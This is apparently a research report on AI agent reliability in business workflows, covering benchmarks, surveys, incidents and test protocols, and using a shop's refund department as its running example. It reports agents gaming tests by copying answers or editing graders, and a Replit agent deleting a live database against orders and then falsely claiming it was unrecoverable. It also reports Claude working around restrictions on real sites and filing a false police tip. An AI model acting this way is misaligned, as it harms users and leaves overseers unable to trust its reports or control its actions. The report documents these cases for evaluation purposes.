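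A time limit can affect an agent's results even when the agent finishes early. In *OWE-Bench*, a test of long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, although 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. It seems to have planned its effort around the deadline. A company that uses the same model and scaffold as a benchmark but sets a different deadline may therefore get different results.

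Which agent scores best can also depend on the time limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when both had an eighth of the full time or less, but Fable 5.2 led by 10 points when both had the full time.

### Passing without doing the work

Some agents have passed tests without solving the tasks themselves. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to answer questions through online research but found the benchmark's data on a public website and copied the answers. Programming agents have looked up the repaired version of a program in its project history. Others changed the grading software to make it report success. A pass in these cases reveals little about the skill the test is supposed to measure.

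A model can also learn published tasks during training, as may have happened with *HANDBOOK.md*. The record of a run doesn't show this, so its effect on a score is harder to measure.

Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 runs of their test for cheating and found attempts to exploit the test in 38, or 1.3%. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. Only eight attempts earned any points. The researchers set those scores to zero, and no model's average fell by more than 0.13 points.

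These low numbers are largely due to the test's design. The grader ran on a separate system with its own clean copy of the checking software, and before releasing the test, the researchers told agents to look for ways to cheat. A refund test is easier to cheat on if the agent can edit the ticket log that the grader reads, because the agent could close a ticket without processing the refund.

### Code that passed its tests but not its reviewers

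Few studies compare an agent's test score with the judgment of the people who would have to use its work. The best known is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives agents real bug reports from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

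Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR counted 68% as the full score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below their automated scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

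Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke another part of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the automated tests don't check. A similar failure in a refund department might be a correct payment with a ticket note that the next employee can't understand.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. METR also expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The review covered three projects and five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The gap may be smaller for newer models.

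The gap may help explain another result that surprised METR. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

### Scores on cases the agent has not seen

*OWE-Bench*, published in November 2026, shows a similar gap with much newer models. Its 26 tasks include speeding up a database and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. The agent has 4 to 18 hours to work and can usually test its solution on example cases. The grader then scores the solution on hidden cases. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 54.6%.

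On the tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both visible and hidden cases, the models averaged 18 points more on the visible ones. The three strongest models scored 64 on visible cases and 48 on hidden ones. When the researchers asked each model to predict both of its scores from the record of a run, the predicted gap was only 5.5 points. The predictions for hidden cases were too high by an average of 21 points.

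The gap between scores on the example data and the hidden data was small when the examples represented the hidden cases well. It was at most 3.1 points on five tasks, including chess puzzles and the design of concrete buildings. It was nearly 70 points on a task that involved detecting faults in machine bearings. Every solution to that task scored perfectly on the example data, but the hidden data came from other machines.

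Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on two finished tasks and told some of them to test every change against the examples. The agents given this instruction scored no better than the others, probably because the examples couldn't reveal problems with other cases.

A shop could create the same gap by adjusting an agent's instructions until it handles 50 old tickets correctly. The agent will probably do worse on the next 50, especially if they involve products the first 50 didn't cover. The gap may be smaller for routine refunds than for engineering, because refund claims resemble each other more than engineering tasks do. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks that leading agents already did well, so their scores don't describe typical engineering work. The hidden cases are still part of a test, so the gap after deployment could be larger or smaller.

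### Tests made from paid projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closer to real work because it consists of projects that freelancers had done for pay. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

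That is a very large improvement in thirteen months, on work that clients once paid for. It is good evidence that agents have become more useful for jobs with a clear brief and a finished product.

In a refund department, by contrast, the records change while the agent works, and a mistake in one case can affect the next. The agent has to follow company rules that the request doesn't mention and wait for approvals. A wrong payment also takes effect at once, whereas a client can reject a bad design before using it. The index counts successful projects, so it doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same project or how much damage its failures would do.

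### What a benchmark can tell a buyer

Faulty benchmarks can still rank agents fairly well. The rank correlation between Terminal-Bench scores before and after the repairs was 0.96, where 1 means the rankings are identical. It was also 0.96 between visible and hidden scores in *OWE-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on *OWE-Bench*, also has the highest of the three scores on the *Remote Labor Index*. In their review of agent failures, Albayaydh and colleagues also find substantial and credible progress in choosing a tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in narrow programming tasks.

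These correlations cover models of very different strength, which makes a high value easier to reach. A buyer usually has to choose between agents with similar scores, and their ranking is less stable. Some agents shifted by up to three places after the Terminal-Bench repairs. Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on *OWE-Bench* if the researchers had used only the visible cases.

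The scores are less dependable than the rankings, and many of the errors make agents look worse than they are. On five Terminal-Bench tasks, agents succeeded at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time after them. Kirgis and colleagues cite scoring faults that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16% on a set of software tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on a test of reproducing research results. Installing missing software packages raised an agent's results on a cybersecurity test by 10%.

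A buyer therefore can't correct published scores by lowering them all by a standard amount. The original τ-bench airline tasks understated GPT-5's performance by as much as 34 points, while SWE-bench Verified overstated how much AI-written code maintainers would accept by about 24 points. A shop can use benchmarks to choose two or three candidates, but it has to run them on its own cases to estimate how many refunds each would get right.

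## How do agents fare in companies that already use them?

Little is publicly known about how agents perform on companies' real cases, though that performance should be better evidence of reliability than any benchmark. Companies seldom publish error rates, and most success stories come from the companies themselves or their suppliers. The most detailed account of agents in live use comes from the people who build them.

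### What the builders of 106 agents reported

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe 20 agents whose developers they interviewed and 86 from an online survey, using data collected between April and November 2025. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval, another helps engineers find the cause of an outage, and a third assists a human resources department. The researchers call all of these agents "deployed", although some were still pilots, including six of the 20 from the interviews.

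Respondents could skip any survey question, so the best-known figures rest on fewer answers than the headline numbers suggest.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether the agent's output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team uses no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

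Thirty-one people answered the question about checking, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose more than one method. About half used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Two of the interviewed teams combined methods. A language model rated its confidence in each response, and experts then reviewed the doubtful responses and a random sample of the others.

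The ten-step limit leaves less room for errors to compound, and a person who checks the work then can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. Almost half of the agents stopped for a person after fewer than five steps.

The 15 teams without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) tested their agents through user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. The drawback is that real users encounter the errors. The other five teams built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

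Teams had practical reasons for not using a benchmark. Regulated fields had little public data, and collecting and labelling examples could take months. One company's agent used different tools for every client, so no single test suited all of them. Feedback from live use can also be slow. The team behind the insurance agent learned of some mistakes only when they led to financial losses or delayed a patient's approval.

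### Less autonomy in exchange for reliability

When Pan and colleagues asked developers to rank their challenges, 38% put "core technical performance" first, more than any other category. This category includes reliability, speed and the ability to serve more users. Pan and colleagues say teams got agents to users despite reliability problems by restricting what an agent can do until its remaining mistakes are tolerable.

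In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, the developers had laid out the workflow in advance. For example, the AI agent in the insurance case looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It works out how to do each step but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

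Teams also restricted what their agents could do. Six let them read records but not change them. The agent that investigates outages, for example, writes a report and proposes a repair, and an engineer makes the repair. Three teams used sandboxes, and one put a layer of simplified tools between its agent and its live systems. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could still bypass those limits when its tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

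About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can often correct a mistake before it reaches a customer. Two thirds of respondents also accepted response times of minutes or longer, partly because a person would have taken much longer. That leaves time for a second check, which is harder to do during a phone call.

The shop would follow this pattern if it kept the agent at the pilot stage, drafting refunds that a clerk pays. But the shop would learn little about how the agent performs without the clerk.

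Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, not abandoned projects. Some abandoned projects may have used the same restrictions, so the study can't show that the restrictions caused the success. Many participants also came from the researchers' own networks and events connected with Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers advise against reading the percentages as estimates for all companies.

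The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than today's. Companies may now allow longer runs, but no later survey has repeated the question about steps. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey from late 2025, also found heavy use of human review, with 59.8% of respondents reporting that they used it and 53.3% that they used a language model as judge. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed agents, which would show what the agents do and not just what their developers report.

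### How a working agent can break

One team in the interviews kept an old model running alongside a newer one because the newer model broke some of its workflows. The developers had adapted their instructions, scaffold and tests to the old model's behavior, and a model with better benchmark scores can behave differently.

Suppose the shop's old model always writes "approval needed" when a refund is above $150, and the scaffold checks for those words before it alerts the supervisor. The new model writes "please get sign-off first", which means the same thing, but the scaffold isn't programmed to detect that phrase. The supervisor never gets the request, and the customer waits. A test of the new model's judgment alone would miss this fault, because the model was right that the refund needed approval.

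This fragility is one reason 14 of the 20 teams used models without extra training. Teams told Pan and colleagues that a company that trains a model on its own data may have to repeat the expensive training when it moves to a new version. Instructions are easier to revise. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, adds in its *State of AI Engineering* report that a change to the model, the instructions or the document search can shift failure rates without any obvious change in the code.

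A company can control when such changes happen by fixing the model version. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studies Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and September 2026, Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. The model's supplier launched new versions on 23 April, 7 July and 9 July, but the live agent stayed the same because micro1 had fixed its model version. micro1 made its own updates on three other dates.

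The researchers could also use the launch dates as a control. If the interviews seem to get worse on a day when the agent did not change, something else must be the cause, perhaps the applicants or the people who grade the interviews. Changes in quality after the real updates are harder to interpret. The first update combined a new model, new software for choosing the voice and a large rewrite of the instructions, so any of these could have caused a change after that date.

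Ordinary maintenance may also cause failures. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns break agents that otherwise work correctly. Suppose the refund agent asks the supervisor for approval on Friday and the server restarts over the weekend. If the scaffold kept the request only in temporary memory, the agent has no record on Monday of what the supervisor is approving. A demonstration can miss this failure because the supervisor approves within seconds and the server stays on.

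### Do 2% or 57% of companies use agents?

Published figures for agent adoption vary widely. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, found that 57.3% of respondents had agents in production. Capgemini's *Trust and human-AI collaboration set to define the next era* (2025) reported that 2% of organisations had fully scaled deployment. Deloitte's *Tech trends 2026* reported that 11% were actively using agents in production. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reported that 40% of large companies were scaling them.

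| Survey | Time | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 1,340 volunteers, 63% from technology | Agents running in production | 57% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 2026 | Respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
| Deloitte | 2025 | Surveyed organisations | Actively using agents in production | 11% |
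| Capgemini | April 2025 | 1,500 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Agents deployed at full scale | 2% |

Much of the difference comes from which levels of use each survey counted. Capgemini asked executives to choose the one statement that best described their organisation: 2% said they used agents at scale, 12% used them at partial scale, 23% had pilots and 61% were exploring them. Adding the first two groups gives 14%, close to Deloitte's figure, and including pilots gives 37%.

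Differences in who responded probably explain most of the remaining gap. LangChain ran a public survey, and people who work with agents are more likely to notice and answer one from a company that sells agent tools. Company size doesn't explain the gap, because LangChain's figure for organisations with more than 10,000 employees was even higher, at 67%. The later date doesn't explain much either, since LangChain's figure rose by only about 6 points in a year, from 51% in its 2024 survey.

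LangChain also used a broad definition in 2024, counting any system in which a language model decides what an application does next. That could cover both a program that only forwards customers' messages to billing or returns and an agent that pays refunds. Adoption figures depend heavily on how autonomous the agents are. Of the 360 managers responsible for business software in Gartner (2025), 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

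Two other often-cited figures are 24%, from the research firm Forrester, and 5%, from MIT's Project NANDA. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) lists both alongside the LangChain, Deloitte and Capgemini figures and attributes the spread to different thresholds for what counts as production.

None of these surveys covers a representative sample of all companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, does, but it covers AI in general. It found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Agents are one kind of AI, so by this measure at most 18% of US firms could have been using them. Large firms use AI more often, and firms that used it employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026).

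Trends are more informative than levels when a survey keeps its question the same. McKinsey's figure for large companies rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the figure for smaller ones stayed at 22%. Part of the jump in the Census series is artificial, because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question, which had covered only AI used in producing goods or services.

These figures measure how widely companies use agents, not how reliable the agents are. A company counts toward the 57% if its agent runs, even if the agent makes frequent mistakes.

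### A drop in trust, or a different group of readers?

The technology news site VentureBeat asked more directly whether companies let agents make some changes to live code or systems without a person's approval, provided automated tests pass. The share that did fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

The 56% combines two groups. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed such changes for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building systems to allow them within a year. So most of the companies counted in the headline as trusting agents either limit that trust to low-risk cases or haven't acted on it yet. The question was also about software changes, and a company that lets an agent update a web page may still want a person to approve the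 agent's refunds.

In August, 140 people responded, and about 118 of them worked at organisations that deployed autonomous agents. More of the respondents had the final say over AI purchases in August than in July. Plumb points out that this doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. The share of respondents who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

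But VentureBeat's two surveys reached separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. The groups seem to have differed in more than their job titles, because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that fast. The fall in trust may be real, but a single month of data from such groups is weak evidence of its size.

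In the August survey, 61% of companies that test agents before release said that a tested agent, or another tested feature based on a language model, had failed in front of customers at least once in the previous 12 months. This is the share of companies, not of agents, so a company that had trouble with one of its fifty features counts the same as a company that had trouble with all of them.

### Two incidents with live systems

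In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from the company Replit and had told it to stop making changes. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the application's live database anyway and then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he later restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

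If an agent deletes a sample database during a vendor's demonstration, the vendor can load another copy. But Lemkin's agent was experimenting on the live database that the application used. His order to stop was only an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. If he had believed the false statement about the backup, the loss could have been permanent.

Watching an agent may not be enough protection, because it can send a command faster than a supervisor can read it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a May 2026 forum post about an agent that wiped a database on the hosting service Railway in nine seconds, though a forum post is weak evidence.

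Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that during tests and work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

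In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay that the police called unacceptable. Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026) covered the incident.

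In this case, the agent was connected to other people's systems, whereas a demonstration usually runs on the vendor's own copies, where submitting a form has no consequences. Also, nobody was watching closely enough to notice the tip immediately. These incidents happened at an AI developer, which tests its models in unusual ways, so they don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary companies.

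Companies that want persistent agents also need them to stop when an action isn't allowed. When a tool breaks, a good agent looks for another way to finish the job, but when the payment system refuses a refund because a supervisor hasn't approved it, the agent should stop. Both can reach the agent as an error message, and an agent that treats the refusal as a fault may try to get the money to the customer by another route. A clear error message helps, but the company should also give the agent no other way to pay.

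### What successful deployments have in common

*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reviews agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and other companies outside the technology industry. One of the clearest measurements comes from Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. It connected an agent to live data from its machines so that technicians could ask questions in ordinary language. In the company's own test, a diagnosis that used to take 20 minutes took about 20 seconds.

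That is 60 times as fast, counting only the time until the answer appears. If a technician then spends five minutes checking the answer, the whole job is less than four times as fast, which would still save Trane a lot of time. Judging reliability also requires knowing how many of the diagnoses were right, but Lorica gives no error rate for any of the deployments.

In several of these companies, people still make the important decisions. Duke Energy's agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers review the results. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but its staff remain responsible for the analysis. Pan and colleagues found a similar division of work a year earlier, so it seems to have persisted even as models became much stronger, at least where mistakes are serious.

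Lyft, the ride-hailing company, gives its agents more freedom in how they work. It sends cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step for the rest, because a rigid script fails when a customer has a problem that nobody anticipated. Employees who know the support tickets write the instructions for simple cases, engineers review them before release, and data scientists test the results. Lyft's approach qualifies the finding that most successful agents follow a fixed plan, since a company can limit what an agent may do without dictating how it solves a problem.

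Preparing data and systems often took longer than building the agent. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent for fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of internal software that it had maintained for years. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be giving each customer the same number in the order, payment and ticket systems.

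Pan and colleagues' interviews and Lorica's examples come almost entirely from projects that survived, so they don't show how often agent projects fail. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trial projects had never reached widespread use, and it responded by building a common platform for running agents. Few companies publish such a figure.

The published gains also deserve some caution. AIUseCaseHub's *The state of enterprise AI* (2026) collected 1,107 percentage improvements that suppliers had reported for AI projects, with a median of 40%. Almost 70% were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if whole numbers were spread evenly. Rounding can be innocent, but this much of it suggests that many of the figures are estimates.

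Surveys of financial benefits also give conflicting results. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, eight in ten organisations believed that agents had already produced a measurable return. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Anthropic sells the models behind many agents and surveyed technical leaders, who often choose these systems themselves. Yotzov and colleagues asked about all kinds of AI and about whole firms, where a successful agent in one department may have little noticeable effect.

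McKinsey's survey is consistent with both results. In 2026, 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their company's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. Many companies also lack the information to judge whether their own agents are an improvement. When Pan and colleagues asked teams whether they had compared their agent with the software or staff that did the work before, only 39% of those that answered had done so.

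## Which tests would show that an agent is ready for a given workflow?

To learn how many of its refunds an agent would get right, a shop has to test the agent on the shop's own cases and rules, in a copy of the shop's systems. The table lists the steps of one way to do this and the failures each step is best at detecting.

| Step | In the refund department | Failures it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the workflow and its forbidden outcomes | Write down what a correct refund is and what must never happen | Rules that staff interpret differently |
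| 2. Use an isolated copy of the systems | Copy the orders, payments and tickets, with no real money | Missing permissions, mismatched records, wrongly described tools |
| 3. Check the end state and the execution history | Compare the payment and the ticket with the answer key, then look for the identity check and the approval | False reports of success, correct payments that broke a rule |
| 4. Repeat runs | Send the same claim five times | Success that depends on luck |
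| 5. Vary the wording and the data | Misspell words, reorder details, move a delivery date by two days | Sensitivity to phrasing, rules the agent doesn't apply |
| 6. Inject faults | Make the payment tool time out or falsely report success | Double payments, invented results, endless retries |
| 7. Qualify on unseen cases | Open a sealed set of recent claims | Instructions that only fit the practice cases |

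### Preparing the cases and the copy

For the shop, a refund is correct if the agent returns the price paid to the right customer exactly once and closes the ticket. Before paying, the agent must also check the customer's identity and, for refunds above $150, get approval. The shop should list forbidden outcomes separately, such as paying a stranger or showing one customer another's address, because an average success rate would hide them. It should also set its reliability target before anyone sees a result.

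Two experienced clerks can test these definitions by grading 50 old claims independently. If they disagree about whether a scratched lid counts as damage, nobody can fairly grade an agent on that claim until the shop clarifies its policy.

The shop should draw the test claims at random from recent tickets, so that gift-card orders appear as often as they do in daily work. Rare cases that worry the shop belong in a separate set, since mixing them in would distort the success rate. The shop then splits the random draw into practice claims, which it can use to improve the agent, and sealed claims, which nobody opens until the end.

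The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a test environment that mirrors live use as closely as possible but warns against giving agents early access to tools that affect the real world. The shop's test copy should therefore have the same tools and permissions as the live systems but no connection to the real payment system or the internet. Its clock has to show the date of each claim, or every old ticket will look too late for a refund. The shop also has to reset the records after every run.

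Programs can do most of the grading, including the checks described earlier for forbidden actions and for changes to other customers' records.

### Changing the claims and breaking the tools

Running the agent several times on each practice claim shows how often it gets every attempt right (pass^k). Changing the form of the claims shows whether it can still handle the same problems.

*ReliabilityBench* rewords a task without changing the correct end state, so testers can reuse the answer key. It swaps in synonyms, reorders conditions, writes dates differently, adds irrelevant remarks and has users correct themselves midway. For example, a customer might write that her kettle, or rather her coffee grinder, arrived broken. With a combination of such changes, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%.

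The shop also needs to test changes that should alter the result. A claim made 29 days after delivery qualifies for a refund, but an otherwise identical claim made on day 31 doesn't. A $151 refund needs a supervisor's approval, while a $149 refund doesn't. An agent that treats both claims in a pair the same way isn't applying the rule, even if it gets one of them right.

The shop's fault tests should include at least a dropped call, an outage that lasts all afternoon, a lost payment confirmation and a false report of success, because an agent that handles one kind of fault may fail on another. If the payment system is down, the grader has to count stopping and honestly reporting the problem as correct, because otherwise the test rewards agents that improvise.

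The tests should use the same scaffold the shop will use in daily work. In *ReliabilityBench*, agents with a simple scaffold called ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents with Reflexion, which makes the model reflect on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a more elaborate scaffold is more robust.

### Deciding which refunds a person should check

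These steps test the agent alone, but in daily use a clerk will check some of its work. *READY or Not*, which researchers at the AI data company Scale AI published in September 2026, evaluates the agent and its reviewers together. An oversight policy is a rule for which cases a person reviews, and the paper's method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), searches for the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target.

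The simplest such rule uses the agent's stated confidence. The agent prepares every refund and rates its confidence, and any refund below a chosen threshold goes to a clerk. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of refunds that go through without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed refunds that end up correct. If 80% of refunds go through without review, 97% of those are correct, and clerks get 95% of the rest right, the overall reliability is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 96.6%.

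The average cost per refund is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of refunds reviewed. If a run costs $0.30, a review costs $4 and clerks review 20% of refunds, the average is $1.10. A higher threshold usually makes the arrangement more reliable but sends more refunds to clerks.

READY finds the threshold in three stages. It first runs the agent on all the development cases, which correspond to the shop's practice claims, and saves the results. It then calculates what each possible threshold would have cost and achieved, and picks the cheapest one that meets the target. Finally, it freezes that threshold and tests it on held-out cases that were not used to choose it.

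READY calculates a 95% lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for chance in which cases were drawn. This bound must reach the target, so meeting the target on average isn't enough to pass. If the bound falls short, the shop isn't allowed to adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases, because they are no longer unseen.

Saved runs are enough only if the review comes after the agent has finished. A supervisor's approval in the middle of a refund changes what the agent does next, so the shop would have to rerun the agent for each approval rule it wants to compare. The researchers describe how to do this but haven't tested it at scale.

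### Sixteen systems on 750 clinical audits

The researchers tried READY on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes or no, or report that the data are missing or medically ambiguous. Sixteen systems each handled 750 cases, 375 for choosing the threshold and 375 for the final test.

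The table shows results for seven systems at a reliability target of 76%. The accuracy figures come from the development cases and the others from the held-out cases.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
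| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews, or 96 more per 1,000 cases. An accuracy ranking would not have shown this difference. Claude's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did, and about 84% of the audits Claude kept were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

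Fifteen of the sixteen systems qualified, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. It used just five different confidence values, so the researchers had few thresholds to choose from. GLM-5.2 narrowly met the target on average but failed because its lower bound was too low.

Confidence was a weak signal for all sixteen systems. They scored between 0.56 and 0.71 on the discrimination measure described earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More accurate systems scored no better on this measure than less accurate ones.

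The researchers assumed, without having anyone review the cases, that 90% of those sent to a clinician would end up correct. When they assumed 80% instead, the share of cases sent to review, averaged across all the targets they tried, rose from 53% to 76%. A constant rate may also be too optimistic an assumption, because the cases that make an agent unsure are probably harder for people too. The shop can measure its own rate by slipping drafts with known mistakes into the clerks' queue and counting how many they catch.

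A target of 76% allows almost one wrong answer in four, far too many for refunds. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician, mostly because of how the test was set up. The researchers chose thresholds that beat the target by 5 percentage points on the development cases, so a target of 85% required 90% there, and the assumed clinicians could reach no more than that even if they reviewed every case.

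The 5-point margin still helped. With it, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed on the held-out cases, compared with 46% without it. A shop that picks a threshold that just meets its target on practice claims can therefore expect to miss that target often on new claims.

The results also depend on what counts as correct. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while reaching the right answer. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share sent to review rose from 53% to 70%.

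One simple rule sent every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer to a clinician and used confidence only for the rest. It required slightly less review on average, 49% instead of 53%, because those answers were wrong more often. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The shop could likewise send all gift-card orders to staff and use confidence for the others.

READY is the most complete method covered here, because it connects an agent's mistakes to the staff time needed to catch them. But its evidence comes from one workflow with imagined reviewers, and none of the systems tested used a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model.

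### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent handles n refunds without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give this record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the agent handles 300 refunds without an error, the bound is just under 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one refund in 100. At 1,000 refunds a month, that could still mean almost ten wrong refunds.

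One mistake raises the number of refunds needed to support the same claim from 299 to 473, and two mistakes raise it to 628. The shop must choose the number in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until the record looks good enough.

The formula counts independent cases, so repeated runs of one claim count as one case. If the shop runs 30 claims ten times each without a mistake, the bound for new claims may still be as high as 10%, because the 300 clean runs cover only 30 different claims. READY likewise keeps all the runs of a case together. Claims from the same customer or the same faulty batch of grinders can also be too alike to count separately.

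The bound is also weaker for any single type of claim. If only 20 of the 300 claims involved gift cards, the agent could still fail on up to 14% of gift-card claims.

A good agent can also fail because the test is too small. Suppose the target is 95% and the agent gets 97% of refunds right. With 400 unseen claims, it can make at most 12 mistakes to pass, but it will make 12 on average, so it would fail more than 40% of the time. With 1,000 claims, its chance of passing is above 90%.

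Severe failures are usually too rare to rule out by counting clean cases. To show that the agent sends fewer than 1 in 100,000 refunds to a stranger, the shop would need about 300,000 clean cases, or 25 years of refunds, so it needs other evidence. A payment system that only sends money back to the original card prevents most of these failures, and testers can check that rule without a model by trying every way around it. A daily limit of $2,000 on the refund account also caps the loss if a control fails.

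Statistical models can extract more information from repeated runs. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used one to estimate how accurate 22 language models would be on questions beyond those in three benchmarks, and to separate the sources of variation in their scores. A large company with a statistician could adapt this approach, but for a shop, counting different claims is simpler and harder to get wrong.

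### Three other ways to score readiness

Other recent methods cover parts of the protocol that READY leaves out, though with thinner evidence.

| Method | What it measures | What its authors tested |
|---|---|---|
| READY | Reliability of agent and reviewers together, share of cases reviewed | 16 systems on 750 clinical audits |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Success over repeated runs with changed wording and failing tools | 2 models on 20 tasks |
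| ProofAgent Index | Behaviour, quality of instructions and data, compliance, governance | 12 configurations of 3 Llama models |
| CLEAR | Cost, speed, task success, rule-following, repeatability | 6 agents, mostly on 300 tasks |

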